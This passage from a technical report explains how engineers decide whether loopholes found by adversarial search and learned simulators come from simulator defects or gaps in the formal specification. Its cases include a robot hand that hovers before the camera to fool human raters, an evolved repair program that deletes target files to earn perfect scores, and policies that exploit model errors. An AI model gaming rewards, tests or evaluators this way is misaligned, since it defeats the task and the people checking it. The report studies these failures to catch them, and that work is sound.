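ε = δ · H · (H − 1) / (1 + δ · (H − 1))

With δ = 0.01, this is 0.8 points out of a possible 10 when H = 10, and about 50 out of 100 when H = 100. At 50 predictions a second, 100 steps last only two seconds.

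The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and it also applies to physics engines. But a learned model's error is probably largest where there are no recordings, so testing the model on recordings can't establish δ.

### The ANYmal D audit

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Joyjeet Singh, November 2026) examines the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The simulator predicts the robot's next state from the last 32 states and joint commands. Each state consists of 45 numbers describing the motion and tilt of the body and the angle, speed and torque of each joint. A second network predicts foot contacts and falls.

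The developers had released a trained simulator and one recording of 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground. Singh rebuilt the simulator, confirmed that its outputs matched the released code's exactly, and trained new copies on most of the recording. He then used the developers' training code to train walking policies inside the simulators, and tested each policy in a MuJoCo model of the robot. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in MuJoCo, so the MuJoCo model was a reasonable reference.

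| | Three rebuilt simulators | Released simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7,991 transitions | 6 million transitions, according to the developers |
| Policy's score in its own simulator | 3.79 to 5.13 | 2.07 |
| Policy's falls in MuJoCo | every episode | 10% of episodes |
| Distance of the policy's imagined motion from the data (developers' policy = 1) | 6.6 to 7.9 | 1.9 |

The policies that always fell had scored about twice as high in their own simulators as the policy that mostly walked. None of the 10,000 recorded rows was a fall, so the network that predicts falls had no example to learn from. The rebuilt simulators predicted a fall in at most one of 512 episodes, while the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in MuJoCo. Even when Singh supplied the true motion leading up to a fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases.

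The released simulator was no better at predicting falls, and missed all eight falls that Singh tested from its own policy. Its advantage seems to be that its policy stayed closer to familiar motion. One likely reason is the much larger training set. Another is that the released simulator makes five predictions at each step, and training subtracts their disagreement from the reward. Singh also tried this penalty on the small recording, but one policy stood still and the other fell in every episode, so the penalty alone wasn't enough.

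Singh also generated 6 million transitions in MuJoCo, a quarter of them from earlier policies, including ones that fell. One simulator trained on this data predicted new motion more accurately than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when the developers' policy ran inside it, the policy fell in 39% of imagined episodes, compared with none in the released simulator. In another simulator trained on the same data, a new policy learned to end each imagined episode after one step, because the disagreement penalty outweighed the reward for walking. He traced part of the problem to his training setup, which scaled the data badly and used only a fraction of it, so the result doesn't show that recordings of falls are useless.

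Retraining a simulator that works can also break it. Singh trained copies of the released simulator a little further on MuJoCo data and tested 18 of them. All 18 predicted motion better than the original both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Twenty training steps at the original learning rate were enough to cause this failure. An engineer who retrains a simulator to remove one artifact should therefore test it again as a new simulator.

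The audit covered one robot with one gait. It used no hardware, and the original recording also came from a simulator, so the audit measures the gap between a learned simulator and a physics engine. There were 80 falls in 80 episodes, compared with 1 in 80 for the developers' policy, so errors in the MuJoCo model are unlikely to explain that gap.

### Distance from the data

Engineers can measure how far a finding lies from the recordings by dividing each state variable and command by its usual spread, finding the nearest recorded row for every step of the finding, and averaging the distances. Recorded runs kept out of training provide a baseline.

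This check would have flagged all three failed ANYmal policies. It is less informative at moderate distances, since the policy at a distance of 1.9 still fell in 10% of episodes. The loophole in which the arm holds the can in the air would pass the check, because the motion resembles part of an ordinary lift. A large distance doesn't prove that a behavior is impossible. The can jammed against the shelf edge may resemble nothing in the recordings, although a real arm could jam it there. Engineers should send distant findings on for replay instead of discarding them.

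### Disagreement among models

Several models trained on the same recordings should disagree more where they have less data. In the released ANYmal simulator, the disagreement among the five predictions at 100 steps had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

The spread was a poor measure of the size of the errors. An error bar of one standard deviation should contain the truth about 68% of the time, but these contained it only 4.6% of the time. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps. If the can's simulator were equally overconfident, a spread of 1 cm after 100 steps would mean an error of about 31 cm, enough to erase the +0.20 margin of the run that holds the can at 1.10 m.

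The five predictions are overconfident partly because they come from networks that share 89% of their weights. Five separately trained models were about twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, though still far too confident. Separate training doesn't help with an event that is missing from every model's data. If none of the training data includes a fall, all five models may predict that the robot stays upright.

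*HaWMPO* (2026) instead uses a separate model to score how unreliable each imagined run is. Training then uses this score to limit the influence of bad predictions. An adversarial search could learn to get around the score, as it could with SimuGuard's flags.

### Replay in a physics engine

Replaying a finding in a physics engine is stronger evidence because the engine doesn't depend on the network's training data. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such replays confirm a learned model's predictions in a falsification task. They trained a model on the logs of a controller's training, which included failures, and used it to choose starting conditions under which the controller was predicted to fail. They then ran 50 proposed conditions per search in the original simulator.

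On average, 21.5 of the 50 proposals for a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright were new failures, compared with 12.2 for a driving task. Few of the other proposals can have been repeats of known failures, because the searches ranked freshly sampled conditions. So more than half of the humanoid proposals and about three quarters of the driving proposals were probably false alarms. The searches were still useful, since the controllers failed in only about 7% and 13% of the logged conditions that the team reran. Averaging ten models also helped, as the best single-model searches found only 12.7 and 7.7 new failures.

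Engineers can also test the learned simulator before a search by running a trusted policy in it and comparing the result with the policy's result in a physics engine. In the ANYmal audit, this test's ranking of 19 related simulators had a correlation of about 0.8 with how well their policies walked. One-step and eight-step prediction errors ranked the simulators partly in reverse. The test may only have measured how far each simulator had moved from the one in which the trusted policy already worked. It also requires engineers to have a trusted policy already.

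### Recordings that include failures

A team can also record the kinds of events that the simulator has to predict. For the can, the team would drop it, let it slip and press it against the shelf, as well as place it correctly. An adversarial search will still find regions that these recordings don't cover, so the team may have to alternate between searching and recording.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop to train robot policies inside a video model. Video models sometimes show a grasp succeeding when it would actually fail, and training then rewards the policy for the false success. The team trained the model on 1,500 runs of the original policy, improved the policy inside it, and retrained the model on 1,000 runs of the improved policy. They also started some imagined runs just before critical moments, such as a grasp, so that fewer errors would build up beforehand.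 Starting from a weak policy, *WoVR* raised the average success rate on a simulated benchmark from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that used a learned simulator without these measures reached 50.9%. The comparison doesn't separate the loop's effect from that of the other changes, which included a better video model.

### Testing robot policies in generated video

A video simulator takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The robot's policy then reacts to these images. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team adapted its Veo video model this way and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. The model ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted fairly well which changes to a scene would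 hurt a policy most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates.

The team then searched for unsafe behavior by adding hazards to the starting images. In one generated video, the robot reaches for a red block and touches a person's hand. In another, it closes a laptop with scissors still lying on it. When the team staged these scenes with real props, the real robot did the same things. Testing in a learned simulator can therefore reveal real problems, but the team published examples without counting the predictions that failed to repeat, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They note that contact with small objects is still hard to simulate, and in one video an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

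Other comparisons with real robots also give encouraging correlations. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose model was trained on a robot's unsupervised play, reports 0.88. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), whose model was trained on failures as well as successes, reports 0.98 across six policies. However, that model received each policy's recorded actions, so errors in the video couldn't affect the policy's actions as they would in an interactive run. The direction of the error also varies. Veo made tasks look too hard, while both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made them look too easy, although that comparison used only five real runs per task and policy.

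A high correlation doesn't make individual verdicts reliable. If three policies really succeed 10%, 50% and 90% of the time and a model predicts 40%, 60% and 80%, the correlation is 1. Yet the model's prediction for the worst policy is four times the real rate, and in a loophole search each false success is a possible artifact.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed predictions from seven video models, mostly against conventional simulators. On a benchmark for two-armed robots, the success rates predicted by the best model had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference, compared with 0.942 when the team repeated the reference runs. The same model barely predicted the stage of a task at which different policies would fail, with a correlation of 0.052.

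The team also chose 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes where a policy's success rate changed sharply from one scene to the other. The models understated the change in 95.2% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement. Whether a can stays jammed against the shelf or falls depends on a similarly small difference in angle.

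Checking a formal specification in generated video is harder still, because the video contains no value for the height h in the formula. Engineers have to estimate the can's height from the images or use another model to judge whether the task succeeded, as *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* did with GPT-5. An adversarial search can then score well by exploiting an error in the video model or in the model that judges the video. A person watching the returned videos can catch a misjudged success, but exposing an impossible grasp in a convincing video still requires a replay in a physics engine or a trial on the robot.

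## Deciding whether the simulator or the specification is at fault

The checks described so far measure how much a finding depends on the simulator, but the engineers still have to decide what to change. If they blame the simulator for a gap in the formula, the loophole remains on the real arm. Blaming the formula for a simulator defect may lead them to add an unnecessary clause, and the next search can exploit the same defect again.

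### The repair test

The most reliable way to decide is to make one repair at a time and see which one stops the behavior:

1. Repair the suspected defect in the simulator and leave the formula alone.
2. Search again in the repaired simulator, starting from the finding.
3. If the search still finds the behavior, change the formula to exclude it.
4. Rescore the finding and a set of ordinary successful runs. The finding should now fail, and the ordinary runs should still pass.
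5. Run the full search again with both repairs in place.

For the can, the simulator repair is the smaller threshold that removes the false overlap. The new formula requires the can to stand on the shelf after the gripper has let go:

F≤28 G≤2 ( |h − 0.95| ≤ 0.01 and x ≥ 0.03 and d ≥ 0.05 )

Here x is how far the can's centre lies behind the front edge of the shelf, and d is the distance between the gripper and the can, both in metres.

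| Run | Original simulator and formula | Simulator repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can placed on the shelf | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Can held in the air | +0.20 | +0.20 | negative |
| Pinched can that flies off | +18.9 | −0.9 | negative |

The simulator repair stops the throw but has no effect on the held can, which fails only under the new formula.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* separates the two faults in a similar way. If throwing the can and placing it on the shelf swap places in the ranking, the swap is model exploitation when only the physics changed and reward hacking when only the reward function changed.

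The engineers repair the simulator first because the new formula would reject the thrown can even in the faulty simulator. If they changed the formula first, both findings would disappear from the results, but the false overlap would remain. A learning agent trained on the new formula could then use the overlap to toss the can onto the shelf.

In step 2, the search should try small variations of the finding, because replaying the old motor commands may drift. If 1 in 100 variations shows the behavior, 300 random ones would all miss it only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The engineers should also run the same search in the unrepaired simulator. If it finds the throw there within a few dozen runs and never finds it in the repaired one, the repair almost certainly explains the difference.

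When engineers don't know which defect to repair, reproducing the behavior in a simpler form can help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, lists reward hacking and simulator bugs separately in a table for diagnosing failed training. Its test for a simulator bug is whether a scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behavior. For the can, a script would close the gripper at the recorded angle and force, without an optimizer. The engineers could then vary the angle and force, which is much easier than varying 10,500 motor commands, and soon learn which of the two triggers the throw.

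Step 3 also needs care, because some clause can exclude nearly any finding. A limit of 5 m/s on the can's speed would rule out the throw, but the speed doesn't matter as long as the can ends up undamaged on the shelf. A good rule is to add only clauses that the engineers would want even if the simulator were perfect. The requirement that the can stand on the shelf meets this rule, while the speed limit only hides the defect.

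### Creatures that fell and creatures that twitched

Karl Sims's evolved creatures show both kinds of fault in one project. The specification was at fault for his walking creatures, which were scored on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, early creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. His swimming creatures exploited a simulator fault by twitching small body parts to gain energy from the integrator.

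Real objects fall over in the same way. A uniform 2 m rod that tips over from upright, pivoting on its foot, hits the ground with its tip moving at √(3 · 9.81 · 2) ≈ 7.7 m/s. All of the rod's kinetic energy comes from its initial potential energy, so a more accurate integrator would reproduce the fall. The fault was in the score, which rewarded speed without requiring the creature to produce it by walking.

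Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before its trial, with friction and muscle forces switched off, until its centre of mass stopped sinking. This changed the creature's starting state but not how it was scored. It would not have stopped the twitching, because Sims turned gravity off in the simulated water, so swimmers could not fall.

There is no record that Sims tried each repair separately against each exploit. However, the system he published in 1994 used the more accurate integrator and still needed the settling period for land creatures. This suggests that creatures could still exploit falling after the more accurate integrator had ended the twitching, as the repair test predicts for a specification gap.

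### One repair opens another gap

Peter Krcah built on Sims's work with a different simulator and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced a tall tower that stood still. The centre of gravity of a 1 m tower is about 50 cm above the ground, so the tower scores far higher by standing still than a small creature can by jumping.

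To exclude towers, Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better. They were even taller, with a heavy head on a long thin pole. Each kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, so the foot swung high into the air. The foot was the block that started lowest, so the creature scored well without jumping.

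Sims had used a slightly different measure for jumping. With zᵢ(t) as the height of part i at time t, the two scores are

Krcah's second score: max over t of zₖ(t), where k is the part that is lowest at t = 0

Sims's score: max over t of [ min over i of zᵢ(t) ]

Sims's score uses the height of the creature's lowest part at each moment. A toppling creature has its head near the ground while its foot is in the air, so it would score close to zero, as would a tower.

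Even this version may have a gap. A creature standing on light legs 1 m long could pull them up in 0.1 seconds. Its body would fall only about 5 cm in that time, so its lowest part would be about 95 cm above the ground without any upward jump. Sims describes no such creature, and his simulated muscles may have been too weak for it. But this possibility shows why step 5 calls for a full search after each change to the formula. A search that starts from the old finding would test mostly towers and might never include folding legs.

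All these behaviors seem physically possible, so repairing the simulator would not have helped Krcah. His second score excluded the behavior he had seen but allowed another he had not thought of. Engineers can reduce this risk by describing what they want, such as "every part leaves the ground", instead of choosing a quantity that happens to be low for the latest exploit.

### Test inputs outside the operating conditions

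A search can produce a failure by using conditions in which nobody expects the system to work. In that case, neither the simulator nor the formula's main requirement is at fault. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, call such failures spurious. In one of their falsification examples, an autopilot must bring an aircraft to a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. If the test input points the nose downward throughout the climb, the aircraft doesn't reach that altitude, but this isn't evidence of a fault in the autopilot.

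Engineers often don't know all of a system's operating conditions in advance, so Jodat and colleagues learn candidate conditions from the tests. Their method spends half its budget on random and rebalanced inputs. It then trains several models to predict the score of an input, and it runs the real simulation only when the prediction is too uncertain to settle the verdict. Finally, a rule learner summarizes all the inputs and verdicts as short if-then rules. One of the autopilot rules was:

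IF pitch wheel ≤ −28 and throttle ≤ 0.1 during the first 300 seconds, THEN fail

The team compared this rule with the handbook for the De Havilland Beaver, the aircraft in the model. According to the handbook, the aircraft can climb only if the pilot sets the throttle high enough by hand and the nose doesn't point down. The rule therefore describes a pilot who hasn't met these conditions.

Over 16 test subjects, the learned rules predicted pass or fail with an average accuracy of 83%. Their precision in predicting failures was 72% and their recall was 88%. These figures don't measure how well the rules identify spurious failures, because a real autopilot fault that made every steep climb fail would produce an equally accurate rule.

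For that reason, the team checked by hand only the rules that had predicted failure without exception. Using the handbook, they confirmed 47 of the 56 autopilot rules as spurious. The other nine may describe real faults or further conditions that the team lacked the expertise to recognize. On a second system, which allocates network bandwidth, an expert confirmed all seven rules. One set a limit on the combined traffic in three priority classes, which he could not have worked out from experience and his existing tests.

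A spurious failure can still be worth acting on. A real pilot may leave the throttle too low, and Jodat and colleagues suggest using the rules to build safeguards against such mistakes. The engineers should also add the condition to the specification so that later searches don't return the same failure.

How they add it depends on the type of search. Let A be the condition that the can starts on the floor, written as h(0) ≤ 0.01, and let Φ be the original can formula. The usual form is "if A, then Φ", which means "not A, or Φ" and so has the robustness value

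max( −ρ_A, ρ_Φ )

This works in falsification, where the search tries to lower the score and violating A doesn't help. In adversarial search, it creates a new loophole. If the search can choose the starting position and puts the can on a stool 0.5 m high, ρ_A = 0.01 − 0.5 = −0.49. The whole formula then scores +0.49 although the arm has done nothing, which is more than the +0.20 for holding the can in the air. An adversarial search should either use "A and Φ", which takes the smaller of the two scores, or choose only from starting positions that satisfy A.

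The program that runs or scores the test can also be at fault. *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study of five automotive control units in which 27% to 53% of test failures came from errors in the tests or their specifications. A search can exploit such errors. Lehman and colleagues describe an algorithm that evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored each one by comparing its output with target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. Rescoring a saved trace with a separately written evaluator is an easy way to catch errors of this kind, provided the search could not alter the trace.

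### Findings that are hard to assign

Two design projects in the same collection show how an impossible result and an impractical one can look alike. In one, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure like the buckyball. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's side asked why the physics model had not ruled that case out. After the physicists patched the model, the search found a low-energy arrangement that violated a different physical law, and the collaboration ended.

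Lehman and colleagues count this as a misspecified goal. Under the repair test it looks more like a simulator defect. The physicists did want low energy, but the model gave the wrong energy for atoms at the same point. A correct model would give this arrangement a very high energy, because atoms repel each other strongly at short range. A clause keeping the atoms at least 0.1 nanometres apart would also have excluded the result, but it would be unnecessary with a correct model. The case is confusing because the energy model was both the simulator and the score, so the same fault affected both.

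The second project searched for designs of optical systems. Its best design met the formal specification and was twice as good as those from an earlier method, but one of its lenses was more than 20 m thick. Such a lens does not violate the laws of optics, so even a perfect simulation of its light rays would not have ruled out the design. The specification was at fault because it did not set a maximum thickness.

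The simulation could also have had a defect. It is unclear from the published story whether it included absorption by the glass. If the glass absorbed 0.1% of the light in each centimetre, only about 14% would get through 20 m. Adding absorption might have ruled out the 20 m design but still allowed an unwanted lens 2 m thick, which would let 82% through. The repair test still works in this case if the engineers check for the same breach (a lens too thick to use) rather than the same design.

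### A bug in the real environment

When a search algorithm plays a video game, the game program is the real environment, including its bugs. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a simple evolutionary algorithm to train agents on eight Atari games. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, one agent finished the first level and then jumped about in a way that looked random. The game didn't advance to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the agent gained close to a million points before its time ran out.

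The exploit worked in only 8 of 30 evaluation runs with the same trained network. The average score was 263,242, which is typical of neither the low runs nor the high ones. The rule requiring 9 recurrences in 11 repeats would have rejected this finding, although the behavior does occur in the game. The 30 runs began with different random delays, which probably determined whether the agent entered the right sequence of jumps.

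If the aim is to score points in this version of Q\*bert, the bug is part of R, the set of things that can really happen. The exploit then earns points without the good play the score was meant to reward, so it is a specification gap. The fix is to change the score, for example by counting completed levels, since nobody can correct the cartridges already sold. If the blinking appeared only in the emulator (the program that imitates the Atari console), it would be a simulator artifact. Neither Chrabaszcz and colleagues nor Lehman and colleagues report testing the bug on a real console.

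The verdict on a second exploit in the same game depends on its mechanism, which two accounts describe differently. An agent repeatedly jumped off the platforms to lure an enemy to its death. In the original account, the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points for the kill to win an extra life. If so, the game worked as its designers intended, but its rules had a loophole. According to Lehman and colleagues, a known bug kept the game from counting the lost life. Recording the number of lives at each step would show which account is right.

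### What the ejected can shows about the formula

The simulator is at fault for the throw, but the throw satisfies the original formula only because that formula never required the can to rest on the shelf. In that sense, every simulator artifact that satisfies a formula but defeats its purpose also reveals an omission in the formula. The omission matters only if the real system can exploit it too.

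For a throw, that takes a short calculation. A can thrown upward at speed v from floor level stays above 0.9 m for

2 · √(v² − 2 · 9.81 · 0.9) / 9.81 seconds

Setting this to the required 2 seconds gives v ≈ 10.7 m/s, and the can would peak at about 5.8 m. Releasing the can at 1.10 m would still require about 9.6 m/s. If the gripper can move at no more than 2 m/s, a can released from that height stays above 0.9 m for only about half a second, so this arm can't exploit the omission by throwing.

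Holding the can in the air exploits the same omission, so the formula needs repair anyway. If the search had returned only the throw, an engineer who classified it as an artifact and fixed only the engine would have missed the held can. Before closing an artifact, it is therefore worth identifying the missing clause that let it pass, then searching the repaired simulator for slower or gentler behavior that exploits the same omission.

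### The dispute over names

Researchers disagree about whether simulator exploits are a kind of specification failure. Lehman and colleagues classify them as "unintended debugging", separately from "misspecified fitness functions". On this view, the search has usefully exposed a software fault, and the team should fix the fault, discard the finding and leave the goal unchanged.

Krakovna and colleagues count the same exploits as specification gaming, because a false assumption lies behind each bug. In their example, the designers of a system that optimizes traffic in a real city assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes. A capable system could exploit such a hole, and the designers could not dismiss the result as a simulator artifact, because the faulty software would be running in the city. On this view, besides patching the bug, the designers have to look for the same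 assumption elsewhere and, in the longer term, build systems that correct false assumptions instead of exploiting them.

Both sides would repair PhysX after seeing the thrown can. They disagree about whether to do anything more, which should depend on whether the assumption that failed always holds in the real world. The throw violated the assumption that a can moves only when something pushes it. That assumption always holds in the real world, so the engineers need to repair only the simulator.

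The can that sticks to an open gripper is different. A contact error in the simulator holds it there, but the failed assumption is that an open gripper has released the can. That assumption might also fail on a real arm if a light can has a sticky label. Under Lehman and colleagues' grouping, the engineers would rightly examine the contact code. Under the broader view, they would also check for stuck cans on the real arm, a precaution that takes little effort.

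Joel Lehman and Victoria Krakovna have since worked together on *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 26 newer stories into five groups. One group covers systems that satisfy the letter of a task without solving it, and another covers systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. The groups "somewhat" overlap. The thrown can, for example, belongs in both.

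*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) uses "specification gaming" both as another name for reward hacking and as one of its six kinds, separate from the exploitation of environment bugs. A count of specification gaming cases may or may not include simulator artifacts, depending on which meaning is used. For a team resolving a finding, a record of which repair stopped it is more useful than the name given to it.

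### A decision table

Some strange runs involve no fault, so the first step is to establish whether the run defeats the purpose of the task. Babak Hodjat's evolutionary system once solved a signal-routing problem with fewer rules than seemed possible. His team suspected an error in the scoring, but when they tested the solution on every possible input, it was always correct. It relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated its rules.

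| What the engineers observe | Where the fault lies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The run does what they wanted, in an unexpected way | nowhere | accept the run |
| The run starts or operates outside the intended conditions | missing operating condition | state the condition, restrict the search, consider a safeguard |
| A separately written evaluator rejects the same trace | scoring program | fix the program and rescore all findings |
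| The behavior disappears when they repair the simulator, and a new search can't recover it | simulator | keep the repair and search again |
| The behavior survives the simulator repair, or occurs on the real system, and a new clause excludes it | specification | keep the clause, check ordinary runs, search again |
| The behavior disappears, but gentler behavior passes through the same omission | simulator and specification | make both repairs |
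| They can't find or repair a defect, and the other checks conflict | undecided | keep the finding open and plan a physical trial |

The rows are ordered by how long each check takes. Watching a run and rescoring its trace take minutes, while repairing a physics engine can take weeks. A team with a hundred findings can't make a repair for each one, so it will settle many of them with a quicker check, such as a repeat in a second simulator.

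### How much a repeated finding is worth

The value of a quick check depends on how many of the findings were genuine to begin with. Suppose that 30 of 100 findings are genuine, and that a check repeats 90% of the genuine ones and 20% of the artifacts:

| | Repeat | Don't repeat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine findings | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Artifacts | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

Of the 41 findings that repeat, 27 (about 66%) are genuine, even though the check recognizes 90% of genuine findings. If only 10 of the 100 findings were genuine, 9 genuine findings and 18 artifacts would repeat, so only a third of the repeated findings would be genuine.

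Few studies report the starting share of genuine findings. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) used automated testing to find faults in small drones in simulation, then tested six of them in the field. Four reproduced, and the other two came from differences in how the simulator handled geofences (virtual boundaries) and failsafe actions. If two thirds of findings are genuine, the check above would make a repeated finding 90% likely to be genuine. But six cases are compatible with a true share from about 22% to 96%, and these were faults in a controller, so an adversarial search may well start from a lower share.

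If a second check has the same rates as the first and the two make errors independently, about 24 of the 27 genuine findings and 3 of the 14 artifacts pass both. About 90% of the findings that remain are then genuine. If the checks share a weakness and the second passes 70% of the artifacts that passed the first, only about 71% of the remaining findings are genuine.

Each check also rejects some genuine findings, and requiring findings to pass both would discard about 6 of the 30. If missing a loophole would have serious consequences, the team should apply the full repair test to a random sample of the discarded findings. If a sample of 20 contains two genuine gaps, the checks are too strict to justify discarding findings, and the team should use them only to decide which findings to examine first.

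## Real loopholes that a simulator cannot show

All the checks so far start from a finding, but some loopholes never produce one. For example, the simulator has no marker, so it cannot show the marker coming off the can and sticking to the gripper.

A longer search can find rarer behavior, but not behavior that the simulator can't produce. Domain randomization widens what the simulator can produce, but only in the quantities that somebody chose to vary. For example, engineers can vary friction, mass and motor delay together, and the height that the formula receives will still equal the true height in every run.

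A loophole can depend on physical effects that the simulator leaves out, on the sensors, on the machinery that runs the check, or on the surroundings.

### A circuit that used unconnected parts

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an evolutionary search run on a real chip instead of a simulator. The chip was a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be set by software. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells and no clock. Many people thought this impossible because the tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds a signal takes to cross a cell. After about 4,100 generations, the search produced a circuit whose output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

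Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connected path to the output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding the cell constant badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suggests that such cells acted through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A simulator that treats the cells as logic gates would include neither effect.

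The circuit worked throughout the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but made occasional errors at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. On another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Thompson suspected that a second chip would cause similar trouble, but did not test one.

This circuit did what Thompson wanted, so it was not a loophole. But it shows that a search on hardware can use effects that an engineer would not think to simulate. If Thompson had wanted a detector that worked in an unheated room, the score would have had a gap, and a simulator that did not model temperature could not have revealed it.

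### An oscillator that was a radio

A similar experiment did produce a real loophole. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a search for a circuit that oscillates steadily at 25 kHz, built from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, without capacitors. Each candidate ran on the board and received the score

a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

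Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k is a constant. The measurements came from 20 samples spread over 2 milliseconds. The score included a because random circuits almost never oscillate, so the search needed some reward to start from, even if that meant rewarding noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using the copper tracks on the board as an aerial. The signals only had to stay steady for 2 milliseconds to score well.

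The score gave no credit for frequencies up to 60 Hz, so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains would not count, but nobody had thought to exclude signals from the computers. An ordinary circuit simulation would have contained no radio signals to amplify, and the same circuits would have scored badly.

The working oscillators also depended on things outside the design. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%, and some circuits stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate. In earlier experiments, some circuits had used the oscilloscope as a path to ground. Once the researchers knew this, they added a resistor to the simulation to represent the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked. So a simulator can reproduce a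 cause like this only after somebody has identified it.

Bird and Layzell argue that anyone who writes a simulation must decide in advance how a device can interact with its environment. That seems right for channels such as radio waves. But a search can still combine the modelled forces in ways nobody foresaw, as when the can jams against the shelf edge.

### Exact states and sensor readings

*The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that engineers can compute a reward from the true state in simulation, while a real robot has to work out the reward from its own sensors. Some conditions are also harder to measure than others. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that object distance can be computed from known positions, but cleanliness requires other evidence.

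Research on formal task specifications has often set this problem aside. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes specifications written as finite-state machines, which change state when a detector reports an event such as "the robot has the coffee". It assumes that the detectors work perfectly, though it calls this unrealistic for many real problems. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), Parac, Nodari and colleagues found that most methods for learning such machines still made the same assumption.

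The handling of missing readings can also create a loophole. Suppose the program that evaluates the can formula repeats the last known height whenever the camera loses the marker. The arm lifts the can to 1.10 m, slides a finger over the marker and lowers the can to the floor. If the marker stays covered for 2 seconds, the formula scores +0.20. Lost readings are common in practice. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) mentions drones whose dropped telemetry causes false readings, so engineers have to adjust the monitoring software by hand.

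Repeated readings can also make weak evidence look strong. In an example by Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, a cleaning robot can't see into the kitchen, and there is a one-in-three chance that the dishes are already clean. One common method treats each time step as independent evidence, so after t steps outside the kitchen it puts the probability that they were clean at some point at

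1 − (2/3)^t

After ten steps that is 98%, although the robot has learned nothing. In a related experiment, agents that had to find gold often exploited the same mistake by digging repeatedly in one square.

The can formula requires the height to stay above 0.9 m for 2 seconds, which means 100 readings in a row at 50 images a second. This protects against independent errors. If each reading had a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 100 wrong readings in a row would practically never happen. It doesn't protect against a reflection that causes a wrong reading, because the error will repeat in every image while the arm keeps still.

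A detector can also reward behavior that hides evidence of a violation. Li and colleagues describe a car that must not run a red light but can't see the light while reversing. If the light is usually green, a detector that always picks the more likely color will output green, which gives the car an incentive to reverse through the junction.

### A hand in front of the camera

A person who judges from pictures is also a kind of sensor. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people repeatedly compared two short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the one closer to the goal. A learning algorithm turned these choices into a reward. The simulated hand described earlier was trained this way and learned to hover in front of the camera instead of grasping the object. Dharna and colleagues explain that this fooled people because they saw the scene from a single viewpoint. Adding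 thick white lines to the picture fixed the problem by making depth easier to judge.

The trick appeared in simulation only because the reward depended on the simulated image. If the program had checked for contact between the fingers and the object, hovering would have earned nothing and the search would not have revealed the loophole. A real robot could still have used the trick if a person judged it by watching a screen.

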